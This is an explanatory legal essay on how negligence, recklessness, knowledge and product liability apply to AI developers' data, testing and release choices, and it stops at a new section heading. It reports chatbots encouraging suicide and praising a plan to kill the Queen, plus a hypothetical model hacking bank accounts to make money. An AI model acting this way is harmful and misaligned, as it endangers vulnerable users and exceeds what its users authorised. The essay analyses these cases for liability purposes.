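# How Negligence, Recklessness and Knowledge Apply to AI Developers' Choices About Training Data and Safeguards

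## The degrees of legal fault and the choices a developer makes

When an AI system injures someone, what the developer owes depends partly on how blameworthy the developer was. The developer may be the company that trained the model or a different company that built and released an application based on it. American tort law, the civil rules under which an injured person sues for money, sorts blame into grades. A company may have to pay without being at fault (strict liability), or because it was careless (negligence), went ahead despite a serious risk (recklessness), or knew that harm would follow (knowledge, which tort law counts as a form of intent). State judges made most of tort law, so it differs from state to state, and they have only begun to apply it to general-purpose AI models.

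### One release, four states of knowledge

Suppose a company releases a chatbot whose safeguards sometimes weaken in long conversations, so that it encourages users who talk about self-harm to hurt themselves. A user dies, and the family sues. Whether the company acted negligently, recklessly or knowingly depends heavily on what its people knew on release day.

A company can be negligent even if nobody there thought to test long conversations, because the standard is what a reasonable developer would have done, and a reasonable developer may well have run that test.

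If an engineer suspected the problem but managers skipped a week-long test to keep the launch date, that looks like recklessness, because they had notice of a serious danger and a quick way to investigate it. If they skipped the test to keep a bad result out of the files, a court might apply the doctrine of willful blindness and treat them as knowing what they deliberately avoided finding out.

Suppose instead that the company runs the test and finds that the model encourages self-harm in three of every hundred simulated conversations, and managers ship it anyway. They clearly knew of the risk, so the dispute is over whether they were justified in taking it. If a cheap fix was available and users were not warned, their conduct would most naturally be called reckless. In California, the family could also try to prove "malice", which opens the way to punitive damages (money that punishes, on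 top of compensation). But shipping a product with a measured hazard is not a legal wrong in itself, and every car is sold with measured hazards. A company that found a small risk, reduced it as far as it reasonably could and warned users might have taken all the care the law requires.

The most serious variation, in which staff act with knowledge, requires more than a test result. Staff are reading one user's conversations and see the model coaching that user toward suicide. They leave the account running even though they are practically certain that the user will die.

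These rules give developers a reason not to test, because a company that tests creates more evidence against itself than one that doesn't. Negligence and willful blindness reduce the problem, since a company that avoided testing can still be liable under either, but a plaintiff with no test result to show the jury will often win smaller damages or find the case harder to prove.

### What the grades mean

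Lawyers usually start from two texts by the American Law Institute, a private association of judges, practitioners and academics. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* condenses civil case law into numbered rules, and the *Model Penal Code* is a template for criminal statutes. Neither has legal force until a court or legislature adopts it, as many have. For example, New Hampshire's *General Requirements of Culpability* writes the Code's four grades of fault into state law.

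Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to show that the company was careless. One form applies to makers of defective products, and courts disagree about whether software or an AI model is a product. Another applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. The Restatement limits this second form to activities that are uncommon and that remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) think that building the most powerful AI models could conceivably qualify, since only a handful of firms do it. They add that courts are very reluctant to recognize new abnormally dangerous activities.

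Negligence is the ordinary degree of legal fault. Section 3 of the Restatement, reproduced in H2O's *Breach of Duty*, defines it as a failure to "exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances". The main factors are how likely harm was, how severe it would foreseeably be, and how burdensome the precautions were; some judges weigh them in an explicit cost-benefit formula. The court has to judge these factors as of the day of the decision because, as Simons (2002) puts it in *Dimensions of Negligence in Criminal and Tort Law*, negligence depends on foresight and not on hindsight. A jury should therefore not blame a developer for missing a failure that no tester could have anticipated at release, but once a test for that failure becomes routine in the industry, skipping it becomes hard to defend.

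Courts define gross negligence differently. In a case about an injured wheelchair racer, which Recreation Law reposts, the court described it as an "extreme departure from the ordinary standard of care". Under that definition, gross negligence is extreme carelessness, and the defendant need not have been aware of the risk. Other courts use the term as a synonym for recklessness. In Texas, gross negligence requires actual awareness of an extreme risk, so a plaintiff who alleges it there must prove much the same thing as a plaintiff elsewhere who alleges recklessness.

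Section 2 of the Restatement sets two conditions for recklessness. The person must know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to anyone in the same position. The burden of the precaution must also be so small relative to the risk that failing to take it demonstrates indifference. The older definition in section 500 of the Restatement (Second), which requires a risk "substantially greater than that which is necessary to make his conduct negligent", is still influential. Rapp (2008), in *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, found 570 opinions that cited that definition between 1969 and 2007.

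Rapp doubts that recklessness describes how anyone actually thinks. People who take terrible risks have often underestimated them and so did not consciously disregard them, while people who were sure of the harm already meet the definition of intent. Rapp argues that judges in these cases follow moral intuition, finding recklessness where denying the particular plaintiff any compensation would seem wrong. This criticism applies to a launch team that talked itself into believing a hazard was minor. The "obvious" branch of section 2 will cover some such teams, but a rule that requires actual awareness of the risk will not.

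Intent is wider in tort law than in ordinary speech. Under Section 1 of the Restatement, as quoted in a CALI casebook, a person intends a consequence if they act with the purpose of producing it or know that it is "substantially certain to result". In *Intent and Recklessness in Tort*, Henderson and Twerski (2001) defend the wider definition with the example of an actor who sincerely regrets a side effect and is sure it will happen, but goes ahead because the main goal matters more. They would hold that this actor intended the side effect. The Model Penal Code separates the two states of mind into "purposely" and "knowingly", and a person knowingly causes a result only if aware that it is "practically certain".

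A company with a hundred million users can be practically certain that a one-in-a-million failure will hurt somebody. If that were enough to establish intent, every large manufacturer would be an intentional wrongdoer. The Restatement's commentary therefore limits the substantial-certainty rule to harm to a particular person, or to someone within a small group in one locality. So a failure rate from a safety evaluation will normally support a finding of recklessness at most. To show that a developer knew harm would result, a plaintiff would need evidence closer to the example of staff reading one user's chats.

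Knowledge of an existing fact is easier to establish. Under section 2.02(7) of the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless that person actually believes it does not exist. This rule, the Code's version of willful blindness, could apply to a developer that strongly suspects what a dataset contains and chooses not to check.

### The same words in civil and criminal cases

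Under an objective standard, the court compares the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, while under a subjective standard it determines what the defendant actually thought. Negligence in tort is objective and, as Henderson and Twerski point out, requires no state of mind beyond the will to act. Knowledge is subjective. Recklessness is mainly subjective, but the "obvious risk" alternative makes it partly objective.

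Negligence means something different in criminal law than in tort law. Simons distinguishes *conduct* negligence, which is taking an unreasonable risk, from *cognitive* negligence, which is unreasonably failing to notice one. Tort law uses the first sense, and the Model Penal Code uses the second. A developer that understood a hazard but skimped on the safeguard is negligent in tort. Under the Code, its awareness would make it reckless rather than negligent, provided the lapse was bad enough. The Code also requires a "gross deviation" from proper conduct even for negligence, so criminal negligence, as Simons notes, is a species of what tort lawyers call gross negligence.

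Simons gives two reasons for the Code's approach. Its drafters wanted conscious wrongdoing to be the normal minimum for punishment, so they made recklessness the default wherever an offense names no mental state. They also wanted to grade crimes so that worse states of mind match worse crimes. For example, killing purposely or knowingly is murder, killing recklessly is manslaughter, and killing negligently is negligent homicide. Tort law has less need for such grading because a plaintiff who proves ordinary negligence already recovers full compensation.

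Scholars disagree about whether tort law and criminal law should define these terms separately. Henderson and Twerski want tort lawyers to define intent and recklessness for tort purposes alone. Rapp replies that the same judge may hear a criminal case one day and a civil case the next, and cites courts in Massachusetts and Alaska that apply practically the same test of recklessness to both. Henderson and Twerski also doubt that fault rises steadily from negligence to intent, since some intentional torts involve no moral blame. For example, a doctor who sets a stranger's broken arm without consent, meaning only to help, may have committed a battery.

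Every developer knowingly gathers data and releases models, so an accusation of knowledge has weight only if it specifies what the developer knew, such as that a dataset held illegal images or that a particular user was in danger. Simons compares David, who negligently drives his car, with Donna, who knowingly drives hers. Although knowledge is supposed to be more serious than negligence, David is at fault and Donna is not, because she knew only that she was driving.

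### What a plaintiff must prove, and what a higher grade adds

Boehm's *A Tangled Webb* lists the four elements of a negligence claim that courts have long recited: duty, breach, causation and harm. The plaintiff must show that each is more likely than not true.

Duty is the obligation to take care. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a general duty to avoid injuring people or their property, owed to everyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk; duties about emotional and reputational harm are narrower. Breach is falling short of reasonable care, and violating a safety statute or ignoring industry practices is strong evidence of it. Causation may be the hardest element to prove in an AI case. The family in the chatbot example must connect a choice inside the company to what the model wrote, and what the model wrote to the death. If they complain about a missing data filter, they must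 show that the model would have behaved differently with it. Harm means an actual injury, so a reckless release that injures no one doesn't support a negligence claim.

Proving a higher degree of fault mostly affects the amount of damages. Ordinary negligence does not support punitive damages. To obtain them in California, a plaintiff must prove "oppression, fraud, or malice" under *Civil Code section 3294*. Malice means conduct intended to cause injury, or "despicable conduct" carried on "with a willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". Fraud includes intentionally concealing a material fact in order to injure, which could matter if a company hid a test result.

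The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3940. Punitive Damages* (2025), the instruction that judges read to juries, spells out the malice standard. The defendant must have been aware of the "probable dangerous consequences" of its conduct and deliberately failed to avoid them. Conduct is despicable if it is "so vile, base, or contemptible" that reasonable people would despise it. A developer could be reckless under the Restatement and still owe no punitive damages in California, because the danger must have been probable and facts that would have made it obvious to someone else are not enough.

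Punitive damages also require stronger proof. Section 3294 of California's Civil Code requires "clear and convincing evidence", which means that the jury must find the claim highly probable. Texas' *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* sets the same burden but allows punitive damages for gross negligence as well as for fraud and malice. The US Constitution limits the size of punitive awards. The Supreme Court has indicated that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages will survive, and that an award of more than four times those damages may be close to the constitutional limit.

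The degree of fault also has less obvious consequences. Legislatures set higher fixed damages for some willful or reckless violations, as in copyright law and the Illinois statute on biometric data. Rapp lists several defenses that work against negligence claims but often fail against recklessness claims, including a contract in which the plaintiff gave up the right to sue. A waiver in a chatbot's terms of service may therefore not protect the developer much if the plaintiff proves that the release was reckless. Criminal liability also usually requires at least recklessness, which the prosecutor must prove beyond a reasonable doubt.

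Plaintiffs sometimes do better by claiming a lower degree of fault than they could prove. According to Rapp, most liability policies cover negligent and reckless injuries but exclude those the policyholder expected or intended. A plaintiff who proves intent against a small developer may therefore lose the insurance payout, which could be most of the money available. Filing deadlines can also favor claiming a lower degree of fault. The football player Dale Hackbart, struck from behind during a game, missed Colorado's one-year deadline for battery claims, so he sued for recklessness, which had a six-year deadline.

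### The decisions that a court would examine

"Building a model" is too large a unit for any of these labels. A developer makes a series of decisions, roughly in this order:

1. Collecting data: the developer chooses what to copy from the web, from books or from its own users, and with what permission.
2. Filtering: it removes illegal, private or dangerous material before training, or leaves it in.
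3. Post-training: it trains the model further on chosen examples and ratings, which shape when the model refuses a request and how readily it agrees with the user.
4. Testing: it picks the hazards to look for, and decides what result would delay a launch.
5. Release: it settles who gets access, with which safeguards and what warnings.
6. Monitoring: it decides what to watch for in real use and who reads the reports.
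7. Correction: it decides how quickly to repair, restrict or withdraw a model that is doing harm.

A developer can have a different degree of fault for each decision. A company may know exactly what it copied, be careless about filtering it, and become reckless only months later, when it fails to act on complaints. Knowledge tends to build up over time. Engineers collecting data can usually only guess how a given document will affect the finished model, while the people who handle complaints may have transcripts. If one company trained the model and another built the application, a court would have to consider each decision for each company, and the application company may have had no say in the first two decisions.

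Van der Merwe and colleagues offer three invented cases that fall at different points on the list. In the first, a company's researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm during testing, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. In the second, a user tells a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a criminal builds a worm with a model whose developer released it without checking for misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the developer is plausibly liable for negligence in all three. Small changes in the facts would change the degree of fault. In the first case, if an engineer had warned that the test environment was not secure, and a day's work would have fixed it, the owners of the damaged machines could argue recklessness.

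### Who can be at fault

The model cannot be at fault. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, explains that the law treats an AI system as software or property, with no legal personhood and no capacity for a guilty mind. Krook's example is the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow. The chatbot replied that the plan was "very wise". Krook thinks a human friend who wrote that would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not rule on whether the chatbot was culpable or focus on Replika's liability.

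Krook fears what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a "responsibility gap", in which the machine cannot be guilty and neither the user nor the developer could predict what it would do. The fear is reasonable in criminal law, because most serious offenses require a person with a guilty mind. Krook proposes new strict liability offenses for developers to deal with public harm and systemic risks. The gap is smaller in tort. A plaintiff who sues for negligence must show that harm of that general kind was foreseeable and that reasonable care would have prevented it, but need not show that the developer predicted the particular act. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that the developer of the model that hacked into bank accounts may be liable, even though the developer never predicted the hacking.

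Companies, unlike models, are legal persons. The Code's definition of "person" includes a corporation where relevant, and companies routinely pay damages. But companies have no minds of their own either, and Rapp sets aside as too complex the question of how a "fictional but mindless person" could be conscious of a risk. Courts look to the people inside the company. For punitive damages in California, the malice must come from an officer, a director or a managing agent, whom the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3947. Punitive Damages* (2025) describes as an employee whose decisions "ultimately determine corporate policy". A model's output is not a substitute for a person's knowledge. If a model writes in its reasoning that a user seems suicidal, nobody at the company has learned of it yet. It is harder to say what the company knew if an automated monitor flagged the conversation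 and no employee opened the flag.

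## Whether software and AI models are products

A family suing over a chatbot can claim negligence whether or not the chatbot is a product. Strict liability for a defect covers only products, so a family that wants to use it must first persuade the court that the chatbot is one. For decades that argument would probably have failed. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) describes how courts treated software as a service and generally settled disputes over it as contract questions, under the user agreement. Some courts now treat software as a product, though mostly in trial court rulings made before hearing evidence.

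### What the label changes

Most American states recognize three kinds of strict liability claim against a product's maker: that the design was dangerous, that a particular copy was made incorrectly, or that the warnings were inadequate (Rinkerman 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*). A claim about an incorrectly made copy rarely suits software, since the copies are normally identical. The other two help plaintiffs less than the word "strict" suggests. Many courts find a design defective only if a safer one was feasible, which is close to asking whether the maker took reasonable care. A maker usually has to warn only of risks it knew or should have known about.

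Whether a model counts as a product matters more to the choice of whom to sue. Anyone in the business of selling a defective product can be strictly liable, including a retailer that had no part in designing it (though many states now protect retailers that merely passed the product on). Some makers of component parts can be liable too. In a negligence case, the family must show that each defendant was itself careless. A company that resells access to someone else's model might never have had the chance to test it properly, which would help it much more against a negligence claim than against a strict liability claim.

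Treating a chatbot as a product also changes some defenses. Under section 18 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a seller's disclaimer or waiver does not defeat a claim for personal injury caused by a new product, so a chatbot's terms of service would protect the company less than they might against an ordinary negligence claim. In the company's favor, many states bar product claims a fixed number of years after the sale, and the company can argue that the user altered or misused the product. Product claims also generally exclude purely financial loss, such as money an investor loses because of a chatbot's arithmetic error.

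Rinkerman also lists situations in which courts have awarded punitive damages in product cases. In one, a company knew that using its product increased a risk of harm but didn't carry out adequate safety studies. Such awards weaken the incentive not to test, at least for a developer that already has some warning.

Plaintiffs usually plead both negligence and strict product liability. Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida in May 2026 over a mass shooting at Florida State University. She alleges negligence and gross negligence, as well as strict liability for defective design and failure to warn. If the judge decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the negligence claims could still go ahead.

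### Mushrooms, flight charts and a bail algorithm

Before AI, courts mostly treated things, but not ideas, as products. Sayidali's *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* quotes Section 19 of the Restatement's products volume, which defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other items, such as electricity, count if people distribute and use them much like tangible goods, but services do not count.

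The leading case on whether ideas count as products is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. The court distinguished the physical book from its text and held that strict liability covers only the physical book. It worried that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas. It also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of its books. So a plaintiff who loses on the product question cannot always fall back on negligence, although a company whose own model composed the harmful text seems more like an author than a publisher.

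The same court had reached the opposite result on flight charts. In *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1981), an airliner had crashed on its approach to Las Vegas. The figures on the pilots' chart were correct, but its overhead and side views appeared to share a scale when their scales differed by a factor of five. The court upheld a finding that the chart was defective. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the court upheld Jeppesen's liability even though the company had accurately charted a landing procedure that the government had designed badly. *Brocklesby* is a difficult precedent for AI developers who might want to blame a model's errors on the web pages it learned from, because they also convert other people's material into a new form.

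In *Winter*, the judges explained the difference by comparing a chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book on how to use a compass. They added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product, but the decision did not depend on this remark.

In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that an algorithm was not a product under New Jersey law. New Jersey judges used the algorithm, called the Public Safety Assessment, to estimate whether a defendant would commit a new crime or miss court if released before trial. A mother sued the foundation that had created it, alleging that a man released under the system had murdered her son days later. The court reasoned that the foundation had not distributed the algorithm commercially, and that "information, guidance, ideas, and recommendations" are not like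 tangible goods. A company that charges a monthly subscription cannot use the first reason, but the second would cover much of what chatbots write. The decision is not binding precedent, even in the Third Circuit.

These cases use two tests, which can conflict. Under one, the seller is strictly liable for the container but not its contents. That explains the mushroom book but not the charts, where the fault was in the information Jeppesen printed. The other test is whether people use the item as a tool that is supposed to give a reliable technical result. Under that test, a model that calculates drug doses for nurses looks like a chart. A companion chatbot is closer to a novel or a game, and courts have been unreceptive to product claims about novels and games. Rinkerman cites *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), in which a federal judge held that the video game *Mortal Kombat* was not a product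 for purposes of a claim that it had inspired a player to stab the plaintiff's son.

### Two answers about social media

In 2023 two judges in California disagreed about whether Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube are products. Young users, parents and school districts had filed hundreds of suits alleging that the platforms' designs encouraged compulsive use and damaged adolescents' mental health. One judge was handling the suits filed in federal court, and the other was handling those filed in California state court.

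The California judge, Carolyn Kuhl, ruled first, in October. She held that social media platforms "are not 'products' for purposes of product liability claims" but let the plaintiffs proceed with a negligence claim. She reasoned partly that a platform has no settled function against which to weigh its risks, and that a company's use of algorithms on each user looks more like a course of conduct than a thing it has sold. Another California judge had taken a similar view of Facebook that March, calling it "more akin to a service than a product", but had not considered whether its recommendation algorithms were products on their own.

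In November the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, considered each function that the plaintiffs called defective, rather than ruling on a whole platform at once. She asked whether each function was more like tangible property or more like "ideas, content, and free expression". Parental controls and age checks were more like tangible property, since many ordinary goods have child locks. Under this approach, a plaintiff does not have to show that software in general is a product (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, *USA Trends and Developments*, 2026).

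Kuhl's approach fits AI systems at least as well. A company that hosts a chatbot keeps changing the model, watching how people use it and deciding whose accounts to close, and negligence law is meant for judging that kind of conduct. Defendants can still lose under this approach. In March 2026 a jury found the companies behind Instagram and YouTube negligent in how they designed and ran their platforms.

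### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first prominent ruling on a chatbot came from Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to AI characters on the app Character.AI and had become attached to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In their last exchange, he asked what would happen if he came home to the character right then, and its reply encouraged him to. Garcia sued Character Technologies, which built the app, along with its two founders and Google.

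Character Technologies moved to dismiss the case, arguing in part that product liability law does not apply to services or intangible content. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of the claims proceed. She accepted that courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products, but only some of Garcia's allegations were about words, such as the characters' sexual messages and remarks about suicide. *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) lists the others: that the company had not confirmed users' ages, had given them no way to exclude indecent content or report problems, and had programmed the characters to imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison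 Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). She relied partly on a 2022 Florida decision that treated Lyft's app as a product in a suit by a person hit by a Lyft driver.

Google was a defendant because Character.AI had grown out of its research, and Garcia alleged that Google had made a component of the app. The maker of a component can be liable if the component is defective and causes the harm. It can also be liable for a sound component if it "substantially participates" in building it into the finished product and the combination makes the product dangerous. Garcia alleged that engineers had invented and first built the underlying model at Google, that Google had supplied intellectual property, cloud services and specialized chips, and that the model's humanlike manner made the app defective. Conway found these allegations sufficient. Law360's *Google,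 Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the order as referring to Google's alleged "considerable level of involvement". Google responded that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it.

The negligence claim survived for reasons unrelated to whether the app was a product. Conway held that Florida law imposes a duty of care on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk that they are in a position to control, and that the defendants had done so by releasing the app.

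On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Setzer's death. In July 2025 she refused the defendants permission to appeal immediately, and on January 7, 2026 the parties announced a settlement on largely undisclosed terms. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, and no other judge has to follow it.

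### Can a court separate design from content?

The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls Conway's distinction "completely nonsensical". He would have held that intangible things are never products. He objects that an app's design is part of what its developer expresses, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He adds that courts may have no power to order a fix, because he reads the First Amendment as forbidding the government to require age checks online.

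The argument about age checks has weakened. In June 2025, a month after Conway's ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age verification on websites with a large share of sexual material (*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*). The Court did not decide what a state may require of a chatbot, but a blanket rule against mandatory age checks is no longer tenable.

The claim that design and content cannot be separated is harder to answer. Sayidali, who was not writing in reply to Goldman, gives the best defense of the distinction: courts have long drawn it. A book of sonnets can be separated into the physical book and the poems in it, and judges have similarly separated apps such as Grindr and Instagram from what users say on them. The separation is easy for some features. For example, a judge does not need to read users' messages to decide whether an app should have asked for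 a user's age.

Even then, the plaintiff has to address the messages when proving causation, because the harm reached the user through them. Conway reasoned that the harmful interactions "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Taken literally, that test is too easy to meet, because every conversation on an app is possible only because of the app's design, just as the mushroom guide could harm readers only because someone had printed it. The reasoning works only if the plaintiff can identify a particular defect, such as a missing age check, and show that fixing it would probably have prevented the harm.

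Goldman's objection is most persuasive about the humanlike characters. On Instagram, users write the posts and the company designs the feed, so a court can at least attribute the content to the users and the design to the company. A chatbot's manner exists only in its words, which the developer's training choices shaped, so a complaint that a character seemed too human is a complaint about what it said and how it said it. If the design and the words are inseparable, a judge could still rule either way, holding that neither is a product, as Goldman would, or that the developer is responsible for both, as the Ninth Circuit did with the chart maker.

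A court might resolve this difficulty by looking at the fix that the plaintiff says the developer should have made. Limiting the length of a session, or passing a conversation to a human reviewer, does not require the court to decide which ideas a model may express, whereas a list of forbidden statements does. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, is hard to place in either group, and many of the suits against chatbot makers are partly about refusals that failed.

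According to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), plaintiffs increasingly attack guardrails, default settings and the rules for escalating a conversation to a human, so that the case looks like a dispute over a defect rather than content. Ulmer and colleagues think this disadvantages even defendants who are right on the law, because a claim that survives the first motion lets the plaintiff demand internal tests, risk assessments and records of design decisions. For a developer that knew about a problem, having to hand over these documents could be the most damaging consequence of having its system treated as a product.

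### The weights, the application or the output

Judge Conway's holding was about the app, but Garcia's own lawyers at Tech Justice Law Project said in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the core issue was whether the language model behind the chatbots was a defective product. This difference hardly matters when the same company trains the model and builds the app. If another company builds the app, the definition of the product determines which company is the manufacturer.

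If the product is the application, the company that released it is the manufacturer, and the company that trained the model is at most the maker of a component. If the product is the model itself (the file of numbers, or weights, that training produces), the model's developer is a manufacturer. Leaving dangerous material in the training data would then be a design choice that a plaintiff could challenge directly. If the product is the output, the plaintiff has the hardest case, because a paragraph of advice closely resembles what the courts in *Winter* and *Rodgers* held was not a product.

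Conway did not have to decide whether a model alone can be a product. Her component ruling suggests that it can, because something Google supplied had to count as a component. But that component may not have been the model, since Garcia alleged that Google also supplied chips and cloud services. Goldman worries that any company that lets others build on its model could now be strictly liable for whatever they build. Sayidali reads the ruling more narrowly, as a warning to suppliers that help customize a model and integrate it into someone else's product. Sayidali's reading fits the facts better, since Conway stressed how deeply Google was allegedly involved. But a supplier can be liable for a defective component even if it did not help integrate it, so Goldman's worry would become realistic if a court held that a model was defective when it left the developer.

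These rules are harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer that posts weights online and has no contact with the people who use them has not participated in integrating the model into another product. A plaintiff would have to show that the weights themselves were defective, and the developer could compare them to a raw material. Courts rarely hold a supplier of sand or steel responsible for what a customer makes with it. The comparison fits a base model with no safety training better than a finished chatbot model released to the public with documented weaknesses. If a user had removed the safeguards before the harm, the developer would also argue that the dangerous version was no longer its product.

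Giving model weights away for free may not protect a developer from liability. Under the Restatement, a commercial distributor can be liable without making a sale, for example when it hands out free samples to win customers. Several companies similarly release open models partly to attract customers to their paid services. A university group with nothing to sell is closer to the foundation in *Rodgers*.

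### The cases pending in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT, Gemini or any other general-purpose model is a product. In May 2026 Google moved to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one", as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* summarizes it. Joshi's complaint had already noted that OpenAI itself describes ChatGPT as a product, but this is unlikely to decide the matter because companies call all sorts of services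 products in their marketing.

Judges decided other questions in 2026. In April a federal judge in San Francisco refused to dismiss or pause a strict liability and negligence suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the judge was deciding only whether a parallel state case would resolve everything in the federal one. According to Claims Journal (2026), a Delaware judge in July let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a defamation claim against Google over false statements by its earlier chatbot, Bard, but defamation does not require a product.

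McWaters and Stubblefield also point to California, where judges have grouped many of the suits against OpenAI under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). They think the grouping shows that courts are willing to accept the plaintiffs' theory. That seems too strong, because the title is not a ruling, and Kuhl rejected the product claims in the California social media cases. The suits against OpenAI were still pending on December 1, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

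### The European directive

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853, which replaces a 1985 product liability directive, lists software as a product alongside electricity and raw materials. Its recitals, the explanatory passages at the start, mention AI systems by name and apply the rule equally to software on a device and software in the cloud. They exclude information, such as the text of an e-book, and "mere source code".

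That exclusion leaves some of the American difficulty unresolved. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader was hurt, and the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive does not settle whether the same advice from a chatbot would be a software malfunction, as the user would argue, or information, as the company would.

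A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, the needs of the people the product is meant for, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Claimants do not have to prove fault. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, most damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes.

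Rules on disclosure and presumptions make it easier for claimants to prove their case. A claimant who shows that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. This is a larger change in Europe than it would be in the United States, where broad disclosure is routine. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses to disclose, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. This rule would most help a family that could not trace a chatbot's reply back through its training. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

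A manufacturer can ordinarily avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses that defense if the defect came from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, and that cause was within its control. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers keeps control of it after release, so if a dangerous behavior appears a year later, the company cannot defend itself by showing that the model was safe when it launched.

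A developer can still rely on the development-risk defense, which applies if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the developer's control. The standard is objective, so a developer that never ran a test cannot use its ignorance as a defense if existing methods would have revealed the problem. National governments may exclude the defense in some circumstances. Finland and Luxembourg had abolished it under the 1985 directive.

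The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company is liable rather than the volunteers who wrote the software. An open-weight model from a large AI company may not qualify for the exemption, either because the release serves the company's business or because the license restricts use too much to count as open source.

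These rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, and lawyers disputed whether those covered software. A model that its developer substantially modifies after the deadline may count as a new product. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with it where they can. Negligence is still mostly governed by each country's own law. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases.

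### The AI LEAD Act

A bill in the US Senate would settle nationwide whether AI systems are products. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) on September 29, 2025. The bill states in its findings that AI systems "are products" and would let injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue developers in federal court.

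Much of the bill is about negligence, although it is presented as a product liability law. Its main provisions, which Rinkerman reproduces, set out four grounds for holding a developer liable. The first two, bad design and missing warnings, require the claimant to prove that the developer "failed to exercise reasonable care". The third is breaking an express promise about the product. The fourth applies to a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when used or misused in a foreseeable way, and it is the only one that resembles traditional strict liability. A company that deploys someone else's system could be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

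The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could give people stronger protection. Its list of remedies includes compensation, court orders, legal fees and civil penalties in suits by the Attorney General. Rinkerman asks what would happen to punitive damages, which the list does not mention. If they are unavailable under the bill, a plaintiff with good evidence of recklessness would have reason to bring a state claim as well. The bill had not become law when Rinkerman presented it in July 2026, and it will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

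## How reasonable care and reasonable design are judged

A court must decide whether a developer owed the injured person a duty of care before it considers whether the developer was careful enough. Developers usually owe this duty when the injury is physical.

### When releasing a model creates a duty

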